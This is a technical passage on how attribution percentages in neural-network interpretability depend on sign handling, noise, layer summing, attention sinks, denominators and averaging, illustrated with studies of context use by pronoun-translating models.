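
### Net totals close to zero

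The net share can be negative or greater than 100%, as the token at −3 and a pair of tokens at +5 and +2 (140%) show. It becomes far more extreme when support and opposition nearly balance. Replace the last score in the example, +1, with three slightly different values:

| Last score | Net total | Net share of the token at +5 | Its positive share | Its absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | 0.1 | 5,000% | 71.4% | 36.0% |
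| −4.0 | 0 | undefined | 71.4% | 35.7% |
| −4.1 | −0.1 | −5,000% | 71.4% | 35.5% |

A negative total reverses the signs of the net shares, so the token that most supported the prediction gets the most negative share.

With ordinary logits, a total near zero need not be unusual. Only differences between logits affect the prediction, so a model can give a high probability to a word whose logit is close to zero or negative. A zero total is more meaningful with contrastive scores, which add up to the difference between two logits, because it means that the model gives both words the same probability. But net shares are then least stable when *sie* and *er* are almost equally likely, which is when a researcher might most want to know what determined the prediction.

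One such case can distort an average. If the antecedent has a net share of 10% in nine sentences and 5,000% in a tenth, its mean share is 509%. Researchers who use net shares should therefore report medians, or add up the numerators and denominators over all sentences before dividing.

The net share also makes less sense for erasure. The net share is useful mainly because its denominator is a quantity we care about, such as the model's preference for *sie* over *er*. Erasure scores come from separate deletions and don't add up to such a quantity, so their net total has no particular meaning even when it is well above zero.

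### How noise builds up

Positive and absolute shares are more stable, but they are sensitive to noise because attribution methods rarely give an irrelevant token a score of exactly zero. Suppose one token scores +5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score ±0.01, half of them positive. The absolute values of the small scores add up to 10, so the first token's absolute share is 5/15, or 33%. Its positive share is 5/10, or 50%, because only the positive half of the noise counts. Its net share is 100%, because the noise cancels in the net total.

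Noise wouldn't normally cancel so neatly. If each small score had a random sign, their sum would typically be about 0.3 above or below zero (0.01 times the square root of 1,000), putting the important token's net share between 94% and 107%. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, that range would widen to 83% to 125%, while the absolute share would fall to 4.8%. The absolute share is affected more because the absolute total of the noise grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while its typical net total grows only with the square root.

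The net share has this advantage only if positive and negative errors tend to cancel. If the scores of the 1,000 irrelevant tokens were 0.002 too high on average, they would add 2 to the net total and reduce the important token's net share to 5/7, or 71%.

Noise can also make a model appear to use context. Suppose the token at +5 is in the current sentence, while 900 of the 1,000 irrelevant tokens are in the context. The context would have an absolute share of 9/15, or 60%, and a positive share of 45%, although it contributed nothing useful. Its net share would be close to zero.

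Zhang, Wang and colleagues found errors of this kind in real attribution methods. They tested seven methods with an approach inspired by needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a piece of relevant information in a long irrelevant text. The methods consistently gave noticeable importance to irrelevant context, and the error grew with input length.

### The order of summing

ALTI-Logit adds up a token's contributions over all the layers. Whether a researcher drops the minus signs before or after this step can decide which token comes out ahead. Take two tokens in a model with two layers:

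| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −3 | +1 | 7 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |

If we add the layers first, A's share is 1 out of 3, or 33%. If we take absolute values in each layer and then add, A's share is 7 out of 9, or 78%. The positive share also rises, from 33% to 67% (4 out of 6). Only the net share stays at 33%.

Both results are correct, since B contributed more to the final logit and A caused more change across the layers. But 78% is misleading as a measure of how much of the prediction came from A, because it counts both A's contribution in layer 1 and the reversal of most of that contribution in layer 2 as influence on the outcome.

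Ferrando and colleagues define a token's ALTI-Logit score as the sum over layers, so taking absolute values of the finished scores gives the 33% version. Some contributions also cancel within a layer, before the layer's score is computed, because ALTI-Logit sums over the heads in each attention block and over all the positions whose vectors contain some of the token. For example, if "bat" makes up half of the vector at each of two positions, and those positions add +4 and −4 to the logit in some layer, "bat" gets 2 − 2 = 0 for that layer.

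Dividing the model into smaller parts can raise the total of the absolute scores but never lower it, because scores with opposite signs partly cancel when their parts are grouped together. The absolute share for the same prediction can therefore differ depending on whether the researcher scores layers, heads or single neurons.

### How much cancels inside a model

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how strongly contributions cancel at the finest of these levels, using components of the model rather than input tokens. A component is either one neuron of a feed-forward block or one channel of an attention head, meaning one entry in the vector the head computes. Each component adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution to the predicted word's logit is a single signed number.

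Oskin studied eighteen models, six that he trained himself and twelve from other developers. Those twelve have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The contributions against the predicted word were a median of seven times the net total. If the net total is 1 and the opposition is 7, the support must be 8, which is still more than the opposition, and the absolute total is 15. A component that contributes 0.1 then has a net share of 10%, a positive share of 1.25% and an absolute share of 0.67%.

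Oskin then asked how many components it takes to account for 90% of a prediction. He ranked them by contribution and counted until their sum reached 90% of the total. In his main model, which has the design of the smallest GPT-2 and 46,080 components, the median was 53 with the net total, 11,974 with the positive total and 23,971 with the absolute total. The absolute count was thus about 450 times the net count. In the twelve models from other developers, this ratio ranged from 106 to 1,102. Five of them show the spread:

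| Model | Components needed, net total | Components needed, absolute total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

Within each row, the predictions and the components' contributions are the same. Only the rule for counting changes.

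The net counts are small partly because 90% of the net total is a small part of the support. In the main model, the opposition was typically about 20 times the net total, so the support was about 21 times the net total, and 90% of the net total was only about 4% of the support (0.9 out of 21). Saying that 53 components carry 90% of the prediction therefore means treating the other 96% of the support, and all the opposition, as background that cancels out.

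#### The case for the net total

Oskin argues that most of the cancelling contributions are background, produced as the model moves information between layers and keeps its internal vectors organized, and that they have little to do with the word it is about to predict.

His most direct test used pairs of places in a text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. The word predicted in one place was the losing word in the other. The losing word did not face the unusually strong opposition expected if models had special components for ruling out a word. In the six models he tested this way, the opposition to the losing word was between 0.86 and 0.96 times its support, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for another candidate word and 0.99 to 1.02 for a random word.

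He also found that much of the cancellation hardly depends on the text. In his main model, about three quarters of both the support and the opposition came from components' average activity over all positions, but the proportion was only about half in GPT-2 and about a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models he checked.

Removing components also supported keeping the signs. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the highest signed contributions from his main model, the predicted word's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other words' logits. When he ranked components by absolute contribution instead, the ratio was 2.9. The absolute ranking includes components that contribute negatively to the predicted word, and removing those can raise its logit. This result isn't evidence for the net total over the positive total, since both use the same ranking.

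In another experiment, Oskin looked for the fewest components that could reproduce a prediction on their own. He set all the other components at that position to zero and let the chosen ones recompute their outputs. The median was eight components, while eight random components never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases. But setting the rest to zero also removes the components that opposed the prediction, so the supporting ones have nothing to outweigh. Oskin partly addressed this by replacing the removed components with an estimate of their routine output. In a separate search, the median was 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros.

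#### The case for counting opposition

Contributions can affect a prediction without being specific to one word. When Oskin removed the eight components that most opposed a losing word, the model switched to that word in 8% to 26% of the pairs. He points out that the same would happen with any other word, so these components aren't specific to the losing word.

Some opposition is also specific to a particular name. When GPT-2 completes the sentence about Lee giving Evelyn a grape, some heads use "Evelyn" to lower that name's own logit. Wang and colleagues had called them Negative Mover Heads, and Ferrando and colleagues found them again with their own method. This doesn't contradict Oskin's finding, because Oskin tested opposition to words the model didn't predict, whereas these heads oppose the word it does predict.

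The net total can also be unstable. Oskin trained his main model several times from different random starting points, and in one run the net total was negative in 39% of the pairs because four attention channels added large constant amounts at every position. When he removed the constant part, that share fell to 3%.

It isn't clear how far this applies to input tokens. A token's score combines contributions that pass through many components, so some of the cancellation Oskin measured happens within the score, before anyone computes a percentage. A factor of seven among components could be much larger or smaller among tokens. Even if most opposition between components is background, a token that opposes the prediction can be important evidence.

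Suppose a model is given "The dog chased a bat. It" and chooses between *sie* for the bat and *er* for the dog, since *Hund* is masculine. Suppose also that the four scores from the start of this section are contrastive scores for *sie* against *er*. "Bat" has +5, "dog" has −3, and two tokens outside the context have +2 and +1. The scores of the two nouns partly cancel, so the context's net share is 2/5, or 40%, while its absolute share is 8/11, or 73%.

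We should count both nouns to find out whether the model used the context at all, because it clearly used "dog" as well as "bat". If we want to know whether the context led the model to *sie*, we should let the two nouns' scores cancel. To compare "bat" with other evidence for *sie*, we could use its positive share, 62.5%. If a study publishes the signed scores, readers can compute whichever version they need.

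### What the sum over layers leaves out

A token that adds 4 to the logit in one layer and subtracts 3 in another gets the same total as one that adds 0.5 in each of two layers. The total shows neither the reversal nor the layers in which the token had its effect. Ferrando and colleagues looked at layers separately for this reason. In one test of subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 XL's preference changed most in layers 28, 35 and 40, where the scores also pointed most clearly to the subject. In the task with "Lee" and "Evelyn", the scores became more accurate and the changes larger towards the end of the network.

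Adding the layers with equal weight may also favour late ones. Late layers affect the logit more directly, whereas early layers often work by changing what later layers compute. In Oskin's main model, components in the later half received about twice as much direct credit as those in the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the earlier half changed the prediction almost as often (29%) as removing the top 16 from the later half (32%). ALTI-Logit traces late contributions back to the input tokens, but it treats attention weights as fixed, so it gives a token no credit for changing where later layers attend.

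The largest omission is the feed-forward blocks. ALTI-Logit divides only the attention blocks' part of the logit among the tokens, so the denominator of its attribution percentage isn't the full logit. Suppose the attention blocks add 4 to the logit of *sie*, the feed-forward blocks add 5 and the starting vector adds 1. If "bat" scores 0.6, its attribution percentage is 0.6/4, or 15%, but 0.6 is 6% of the full logit of 10.

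We can't correct this by putting 10 in the denominator, because part of the feed-forward blocks' 5 may also be due to "bat". An attention block can bring information about the bat to the position of the pronoun, where a feed-forward block then uses it to raise the logit of *sie*. ALTI-Logit gives "bat" credit for what the attention block itself added to the logit, but not for what the feed-forward block added there as a result. (Feed-forward blocks at earlier positions are different. They change vectors that attention blocks later read, so some of their effect does end up in the token scores.)

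Ferrando and colleagues' own analysis includes examples of this in feed-forward blocks. One neuron favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". The word that determines whether the noun is singular or plural is in the input, but ALTI-Logit doesn't assign either neuron's direct contribution to that word.

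Oskin's counts suggest that such contributions are common. In eleven of the models from other developers, attention channels made up only 22% to 40% of the components needed to reach 90% of the net total, and feed-forward neurons made up the rest. These are percentages of components, not of the logit, and they depend on what counts as a component. In Oskin's main model, attention's share was 27% when he counted channels and 45% when he counted whole heads.

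The omitted part can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose the attention blocks favour *er* over *sie* by 0.5, the feed-forward blocks favour *sie* over *er* by 1.5, and the starting vector favours neither. The model then prefers *sie* by 1.0, but the contrastive ALTI-Logit scores for *sie* add up to −0.5. If "bat" scores +0.5, its net share is −100%, even though it supported the pronoun the model chose.

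## How do the choice of tokens and the length of the text change the percentage?

Two researchers can start from the same scores for the same pronoun and report that the antecedent received 4% or 20%, because they compared it with different parts of the input. Readers of an attribution percentage therefore need to know several things besides the scoring method:

- who marked the relevant tokens, whether repeated mentions count, and how the researcher joined word pieces into words
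- whether the total includes instructions, special tokens and the output written so far
- how long the inputs were
- how the researcher averaged over examples

### Marking the relevant tokens

Coreference software, which finds words in a text that refer to the same thing, marked the antecedents in ContraPro. Because such software makes mistakes, Mohammed and Niculae (February 2024) compared its markings with French examples in which expert translators had marked the words that help choose the pronoun.

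With the software's markings, the antecedents received 2.59% in a model that reads the context and the current sentence as one text, and 0.25% in a model with separate encoders. With the translators' markings, they received 1.03% and 0.53%. Mohammed and Niculae concluded that software is a good alternative to human annotation, because the first model was ahead both times. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank models. But the first model's lead shrank from about ten times to about two, so percentages based on different markings aren't comparable. (The examples also differed, about 8,000 for the software and 5,961 for the translators, which may explain part of the change.)

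Two sets of marked tokens can differ without either being wrong. In *eine Fledermaus*, the article *eine* shows that the noun is feminine, so a translator might mark it. A model could also take the gender from the article. If the subset contains only *Fledermaus*, the percentage excludes the attribution to *eine*, even though the model used the right evidence.

Repeated mentions raise a similar problem. Suppose the context is "A bat flew in. The bat is asleep", and the two mentions of "bat" receive 1% and 5%. The antecedent has 1% if only the first mention counts and 6% if both do. Mohammed and Niculae scored only the first mention, which they acknowledge might penalize a model that relies on a later one. This choice made little difference in their data, which had an average of 1.09 antecedents per example for German and 1.18 for French. It would matter much more in a long document that mentions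 the same character on every page.

A long word such as *Fledermaus* may be split into three tokens, so we must also choose how to combine their scores. Suppose the tokens score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest of the input consists of single-token words with a total score of 3.4. If we add the three scores, the word gets 0.6 out of 4.0, or 15%. If we average them, it gets 0.2 out of 3.6, or 5.6%. Adding is the better default because it leaves the total unchanged. With input erasure, a researcher can also remove the whole word at once. This can give a higher score than removing the tokens separately, since a model may still recognize a word with one token missing.

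### What counts as the whole input

A large language model's input contains more than the text to translate. In their October 2024 preprint, Mohammed and Niculae put the label "English:" or "German:" before each sentence. For TowerInstruct only, they also added the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns in a chat. Their formula divides by the scores of the whole input, which should include all of these tokens. But they don't say whether they left out any special tokens, or whether the labels between the context sentences counted as context.

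Here is an invented input of 300 tokens, with scores that add up to 100:

| Part of the input | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Begin-of-text token | 1 | 50 |
| Instructions, labels and chat markers | 39 | 10 |
| Antecedent | 3 | 4 |
| Rest of the context | 157 | 16 |
| Current source sentence | 50 | 8 |
| Its translation so far | 50 | 12 |

The antecedent's score is always 4, but its percentage depends on what we divide by:

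| Denominator | Total score | Antecedent's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 100 | 4% |
| Without the begin-of-text token | 50 | 8% |
| Also without instructions, labels and markers | 40 | 10% |
| Context only | 20 | 20% |

All of these denominators are valid. The first compares the antecedent with the whole input, and the last compares it only with the rest of the context, which is useful for checking whether the model picked out the right word there. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes this choice part of its definition of attribution. The researcher first chooses a set of "sources", such as the context without the user's question, and the method scores only those.

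Some researchers also remove tokens they consider uninformative. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) excluded punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This suits their purpose of comparing the words behind a model's answer with the words behind its explanation. But if the excluded tokens had high scores, removing them raises the percentages of all the remaining tokens.

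Whether to include the translation so far in the total is a separate decision. Voita and colleagues found that the source's share falls as the translation grows, so an antecedent can get a lower percentage just because the pronoun comes late in the sentence. Leaving out the translation so far would avoid this, but it would also hide any evidence about gender in the words already written. Reporting the translation's share separately lets readers calculate the percentage either way.

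### Attention sinks

In the example, half the total score belongs to a token that only marks the beginning of the text. Real models can produce similar results because of attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the attention heads of Llama and other widely used models.

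A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token is a natural place for it. In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every position can attend to the first token, while the first token receives no information from any other.

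Models come to depend on these tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered this while trying to process endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The model's predictions became far worse once the first few tokens were no longer in memory. Keeping four of them solved the problem, even though they had almost no meaning.

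Attention sinks can get high attribution scores, although high attention doesn't always produce them. Arras and colleagues plotted ALTI-Logit scores for five sentences in Llama-3.2-1B to see which words explained the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. The verb's subject scored highly, but so did the begin-of-text token, which cannot affect whether a verb should be singular. AttnLRP's scores for the same sentences were more concentrated on the subject. The sample was small, and they chose the sentences in which the model most strongly preferred one verb form.

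In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale, although they were explaining the activity of neurons inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than its predictions. They sampled 128 feed-forward neurons from each layer, looked for the passages in 1,000 web documents that activated them most, and used a form of relevance propagation to trace each neuron's activity back to the input tokens. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-text token. They suspected that this token was an attention sink and excluded it from their analysis.

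Removing a sink from the denominator raises every other token's percentage by the same factor. If the sink's share is b, written as a fraction, then

new percentage = old percentage / (1 − b)

This doesn't change how the remaining tokens compare with each other within one prediction, but it can change how two models compare:

| | Sink's percentage | Antecedent's percentage | After removing the sink |
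|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Model B | 10% | 6% | 6.7% |

Model B seems to use the antecedent more than model A does, but removing the sink reverses the order. Differences like this are likely between models of different designs. Some newer models have gated attention, which lets a head output nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that such a head no longer needs a sink.

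Whether we should remove the sink depends on what it does, and researchers disagree about that. Some think a head attends to the sink when it has nothing to contribute, while others think the model stores information there for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that supports the second view and argues that the sink contains information about the whole input. That can't be true of a begin-of-text token in a decoder-only model, because the token is always the same and receives no information from later tokens, so its vector is the same for every text. The token can still affect a prediction, much as a learned bias does. ALTI doesn't assign biases to any token, which is a good reason to leave the begin-of-text token out when we compare the antecedent with other words.

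Removing the first token may not be enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form at uninformative tokens anywhere in the text. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters among the usual places for sinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a long run of one repeated word receives about as much attention as the first token in an ordinary sentence. If full stops or line breaks in the context act as sinks, the context can get a high percentage even if the model uses none of its words. Unlike a begin-of-text token, these later sinks can contain information from the words before them, so removing them may also remove some of the model's use of the context.

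In models that don't add a begin-of-text token, the sink may be an ordinary word. If that word is the antecedent, its percentage will be too high for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. A researcher can test for this by putting a neutral sentence in front of the text and checking whether the percentage changes.

### The length baseline

If an attribution method spread its scores evenly over the input, each subset would receive a percentage equal to its share of the tokens. We can call this the length baseline:

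length baseline = 100 × (number of tokens in S) / (number of tokens in X)

ratio to baseline = AP(S) / (length baseline)

For 3 tokens out of 300, the baseline is 1%. If they receive 4%, the ratio is 4, so the average token in S has four times the score of the average token in the input. If 3 tokens out of 60 receive 10%, their percentage is higher, but the baseline is 5%, so the ratio is only 2.

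This matters whenever the inputs differ in length. Mohammed and Niculae gave their models up to five earlier sentences in the February paper and two in the October attribution analysis, so an antecedent shared the total with more tokens in the February paper. Suppose more context lengthens an input from 300 to 600 tokens and the antecedent's percentage falls from 4% to 2.5%. The ratio rises from 4 to 5, so the scores are more concentrated on the antecedent even though its percentage fell.

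Arras and colleagues' results show the effect in real models. They measured how much of the positive score fell on the verb's subject, which is the subject's positive share. As a baseline, they gave the tokens random scores:

| Model | Subject's share with AttnLRP | Share with random scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 26.0% | 4.0% | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 31.8% | 15.1% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 38.7% | 12.7% | 3.0 |

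BERT has the lowest percentage but the highest ratio. Its inputs averaged 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the other two models. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference in length to how the models split words into tokens. Another likely reason is that BERT received the whole sentence, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the part before the verb.

The ratio doesn't make inputs of different lengths fully comparable either. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, the ratio can reach 100 for 3 tokens out of 300, but only 20 for 3 out of 60. Long inputs therefore allow higher ratios, although short inputs tend to produce higher percentages. It is best to report the percentage with the number of tokens in S and X, so that readers can calculate the ratio.

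### Matched random subsets

An even spread is a convenient reference point, but we have no reason to expect one from a real model. Nouns may score higher than commas regardless of what the model is predicting, and recent words may score higher than distant ones. Studies of worked examples in prompts have also found that position has an effect.

Some of these preferences come from the attribution method or the model's training rather than from anything useful in the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, showed this with a task that was impossible to learn. They generated 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, labelled them at random, and trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on them. The classifiers did no better than chance. Because no position or type of token contained any evidence about the label, every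 position should have been equally likely to receive the highest score.

For ModernBERT, one gradient method was strongly biased towards the first position. Integrated gradients was less biased towards particular positions but favoured full stops over commas. To rule out chance, Kamp and colleagues trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points and compared the results with simulated explanations in which positions were chosen at random. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the patterns differed more between the trained classifiers than between the simulations. The classifiers were trained on artificial text, so the size of the effect could be quite different in translation models.

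A better baseline is therefore a random subset that resembles the antecedent. The subset has to match the antecedent in number of tokens, type of word, distance from the pronoun and language. If the researcher drew any three tokens instead, the average percentage would be exactly the length baseline. For example, if the antecedent is a noun two sentences back that appears in both English and German, its match should be another noun two sentences back that appears in both languages. Once the scores exist, this takes almost no extra computation, because the researcher only has to add up different scores.

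Suppose the antecedent receives 4% and matched nouns receive 3.2% on average. The antecedent's share is then 4 times the length baseline of 1%, but only 1.25 times the average for matched nouns. Most of its apparent advantage over the length baseline comes from being a noun in that position.

A short sentence may contain only one other noun, or none, so researchers can make the comparison over the whole dataset instead. They draw one matched subset for each example, average the percentages, and repeat this many times to see how often the result is at least as high as the average for the real antecedents. They have to exclude examples without a match from both averages.

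*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a significance test of this kind for explanations in general. If B is the number of random repetitions and k is how many of them do at least as well as the real result, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers controls the rate of false positives. If 29 out of 999 repetitions reach the antecedents' average, p is 30/1,000, or 3%. The paper itself proposes randomizing the model instead of the subset, for example by replacing all its weights with random numbers and running the same attribution method again. If antecedents still received about 4% in the randomized model, the percentage would come from the method, the model's design or the layout of the text, since a model with random weights hasn't learned anything about pronouns.

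### Averaging over examples

There are two ways to combine many examples into one percentage. We can calculate a percentage for each example and average them, or add up the antecedents' scores and divide by the sum of the totals. The results can be far apart:

| | Antecedent's score | Total score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Example 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Both, summed | 3 | 104 | 2.9% |

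The average of the two percentages is 25.5%. Summing first gives 2.9%, because the second example then has 25 times as much weight as the first. Mohammed and Niculae don't specify which method they used. For ALTI+, both methods give the same result as long as the totals cover the whole input, since each total is 1.

ALTI-Logit totals vary from one prediction to the next. Logits have no absolute scale, so a large total doesn't make an example more important, and for positive and absolute shares it is usually better to average the percentages. For net shares, whose totals can be close to zero, it is better to sum the scores across examples before calculating the percentage. Summing also makes more sense for contrastive scores, since examples with a strong preference for *sie* over *er* then count for more.

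The length baseline has to follow the same rule. If one input has 5 tokens and another has 45, the baseline for a single token is 20% in the first and 2.2% in the second, an average of 11.1%. Dividing 1 by the average length of 25 tokens would give only 4%. This helps explain why the random scores of Arras and colleagues gave the subject 12.7% in Llama, rather than the 9.1% expected for 1 token out of an average of 11.

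An average can also hide large differences between examples. Suppose the antecedent receives 1% in 1,900 out of 2,000 examples and 41% in the other 100. The mean is 3%, although no example has that value. The standard deviation, which describes the spread of the examples, is 8.7 percentage points. The standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean, is about 0.2. A paper could report either "3% ± 8.7" or "3% ± 0.2" for the same data, so it has to state whether the second number is the standard deviation or the standard error.

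The median and a few percentiles describe such lopsided data better than a standard deviation. Here the median is 1%, and the 99th percentile is 41%. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of the mean by bootstrapping. They draw 2,000 examples at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, calculate the mean, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of these means gives a confidence interval. With subtitles, drawing whole films is safer than drawing single sentences, because sentences from the same film share characters and vocabulary, so they aren't independent.

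Researchers comparing two models on the same sentences should calculate the difference for each sentence and then bootstrap those differences. Some antecedents are easier than others for any model to pick out, and subtracting within each sentence removes much of that variation.

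## What has the measure shown about translation models' use of context?

Mohammed and Niculae found that, among small encoder-decoder models, a low attribution percentage correctly identified one that ignored its context. Among the large language models they tested, the antecedent received only a few percent of the attribution, and the models did not differ in any clear pattern.

### Small encoder-decoder models

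For their February 2024 study, Mohammed and Niculae trained three small models each for German and French: a sentence-level model, a concatenation model with the single-encoder design described earlier, and a multi-encoder model with three separate encoders. They also tested the sentence-level model with five earlier sentences in front of the current one, though it had learned only from single sentences.

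For French, they used a counterpart to ContraPro by Lopes and colleagues, which has 14,000 examples of "it" and "they", divided equally among *il*, *elle*, *ils* and *elles*. Keeping only antecedents one to five sentences back left 9,482 examples in German and 8,014 in French. The attribution percentages below come from ALTI+, and the accuracy columns show how often each model preferred the correct pronoun in the contrastive test:

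| Model | Antecedent | Context | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: sentence-level, given context | 1.69% | 89.71% | 42% | 47% |
| German: concatenation | 2.86% | 78.09% | 45% | 58% |
| German: multi-encoder | 0.07% | 2.36% | 43% | 43% |
| French: sentence-level, given context | 3.57% | 84.38% | 76% | 81% |
| French: concatenation | 2.59% | 76.19% | 76% | 85% |
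| French: multi-encoder | 0.25% | 3.07% | 76% | 75% |

The clearest result is for the multi-encoder model. Its context received 2% to 3% of the attribution, and its accuracy was practically the same with and without context, which suggests that the model really was failing to use it. Mohammed and Niculae caution that they tried only one multi-encoder design, which simply joins the encoders' outputs, and that more elaborate designs might use context better.

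The measure is a worse guide to the other two models. In German, the concatenation model had the higher antecedent percentage and gained more accuracy from context. In French, the sentence-level model had the higher percentage but the lower accuracy. The sentence-level model could also barely translate when given context. On French TED talks, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 36.2 without context to 9.4 with it. The attribution analysis can't detect this drop because force-decoding gives the model a correct translation up to the pronoun.

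Mohammed and Niculae recommend treating the antecedent's percentage and pronoun accuracy as separate criteria. They plotted the French percentages against an accuracy score (F1) for the pronouns in the models' own translations. The concatenation model was more accurate than the sentence-level model with context (49% to 48%) but had a lower antecedent percentage. The multi-encoder model did worse than both on both criteria. Its accuracy of 44% was the same as that of the sentence-level model without context, whose antecedent percentage is zero by definition because the antecedent isn't in its input.

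The French ranking stayed the same with the translators' markings discussed in the previous section, which come from Yin and colleagues' SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations) dataset. The sentence-level model with context still ranked first, with 1.25% of attribution on the antecedent. The whole context received 87.12% in that model, 74.23% in the concatenation model and 2.49% in the multi-encoder model.

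### Comparing the percentages with text length

Mohammed and Niculae don't compare these percentages with the length baseline, but we can estimate that baseline. If all sentences are equally long, five context sentences out of six contain about 83% of the tokens. The share is higher when the pronoun comes first in the German sentence, because the input then contains six English sentences but only the five German ones from the context. Context makes up ten of those eleven sentences, or 91%.

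The concatenation model's 78% for the German context is thus slightly less than an even spread would give, and the sentence-level model's 90% is about what we would expect, so neither figure shows a special reliance on context. But the multi-encoder model's 2.36% is much too low for length to explain.

We can make a similar estimate for the antecedent. Mohammed and Niculae count 599,197 tokens in the 70,718 sentences of the German ContraPro data, or about 8.5 per sentence. An input with five context sentences would therefore have roughly 100 tokens across the two languages. If the antecedent were one token in each language, its share under an even spread would be 2%. The concatenation model's 2.86% is a little above that baseline, and the sentence-level model's 1.69% is a little below it. The baseline would be higher for longer antecedents, so even 2.86% is only weak evidence that the model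 relied on the antecedent more than on other tokens.

A second calculation, also not in the paper, changes the ranking. Dividing the antecedent's percentage by the context's percentage shows how much of the context's attribution went to the right words:

| Model | German | French | French, translators' markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, given context | 1.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Concatenation | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
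| Multi-encoder | 3.0% | 8.1% | 21.3% |

The multi-encoder model ranks first in French by the new ratio, though it ranked last by the original percentage. The ratio measures how well a model selects words within the context, whereas the percentage also depends on how much the model takes from the context overall. The multi-encoder model took very little from the context, but a disproportionate share of that came from the antecedent. This didn't help its translations, since its accuracy in French was 76% without context and 75% with it.

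### Correct, random and missing context

Mohammed and Niculae also tested the models without attribution by changing the context and measuring the effect on translations of TED talks. The correct context was the five previous English sentences and the model's own translations of them. The random context was about as many tokens, drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

Besides BLEU, they used conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI, which Fernandes and colleagues had introduced in 2021. CXMI measures whether context makes a human translation more probable according to the model:

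CXMI = H(y | x) − H(y | x, C)

Here x is the source sentence, y is its human translation and C is the context. H is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the words of y. CXMI is positive when context makes the human translation more probable and negative when context makes it less probable.

Most words don't depend on earlier sentences, so even useful context gives a small value. If context doubled the probability of one word in fifty and left the other words unchanged, CXMI would be 0.69/50, or about 0.014, using natural logarithms. These are the German results:

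| Model | BLEU, no context | BLEU, correct context | BLEU, random context | CXMI, correct context | CXMI, random context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 23.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −2.100 | −2.980 |
| Concatenation | 23.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 | +0.014 | −0.320 |
| Multi-encoder | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The multi-encoder model had the best BLEU score, but its translations were as good with random tokens as with the real context. This agrees with its low attribution percentage. In French, its CXMI was +0.002 in both conditions. Mohammed and Niculae compare models only by the sign of CXMI, because the multi-encoder model has a different number of parameters, which affects its probabilities.

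The difference between correct and random context has been taken as evidence that the concatenation model uses the correct context. The BLEU scores alone support this only weakly, because the model did no better with the correct context (23.3) than with no context (23.4). The difference comes entirely from random tokens lowering the score, and those tokens are unlike anything in the training data. The positive CXMI is stronger evidence, and the rise in German pronoun accuracy from 45% to 58% is the strongest.

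The benefit of context is hard to see in TED talks because they contain few pronouns that need it. Mohammed and Niculae's software found 180 such pronouns in 40,877 German tokens, or 0.4%, compared with 2.4% in ContraPro. On the TED talks, the three models' F1 scores for pronouns were all between 60% and 62% when each model received the kind of input it was trained for. On ContraPro, the concatenation model scored 48%, the multi-encoder model 40%, and the sentence-level model, which uses no context, 39%.

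### Five large language models

In their 2025 study, Mohammed and Niculae computed attribution percentages for five language models from 2023 and 2024. Four have 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 and three translation models built from it, ALMA, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. The fifth, EuroLLM-9B-Inst, is a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages. They used 2,000 ContraPro examples, each with two context sentences.

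Mohammed and Niculae show the percentages in a chart without giving the numbers, but its axes indicate the approximate range:

| Method | Context | Antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | about 20% to 40% | about 2% to 6% |
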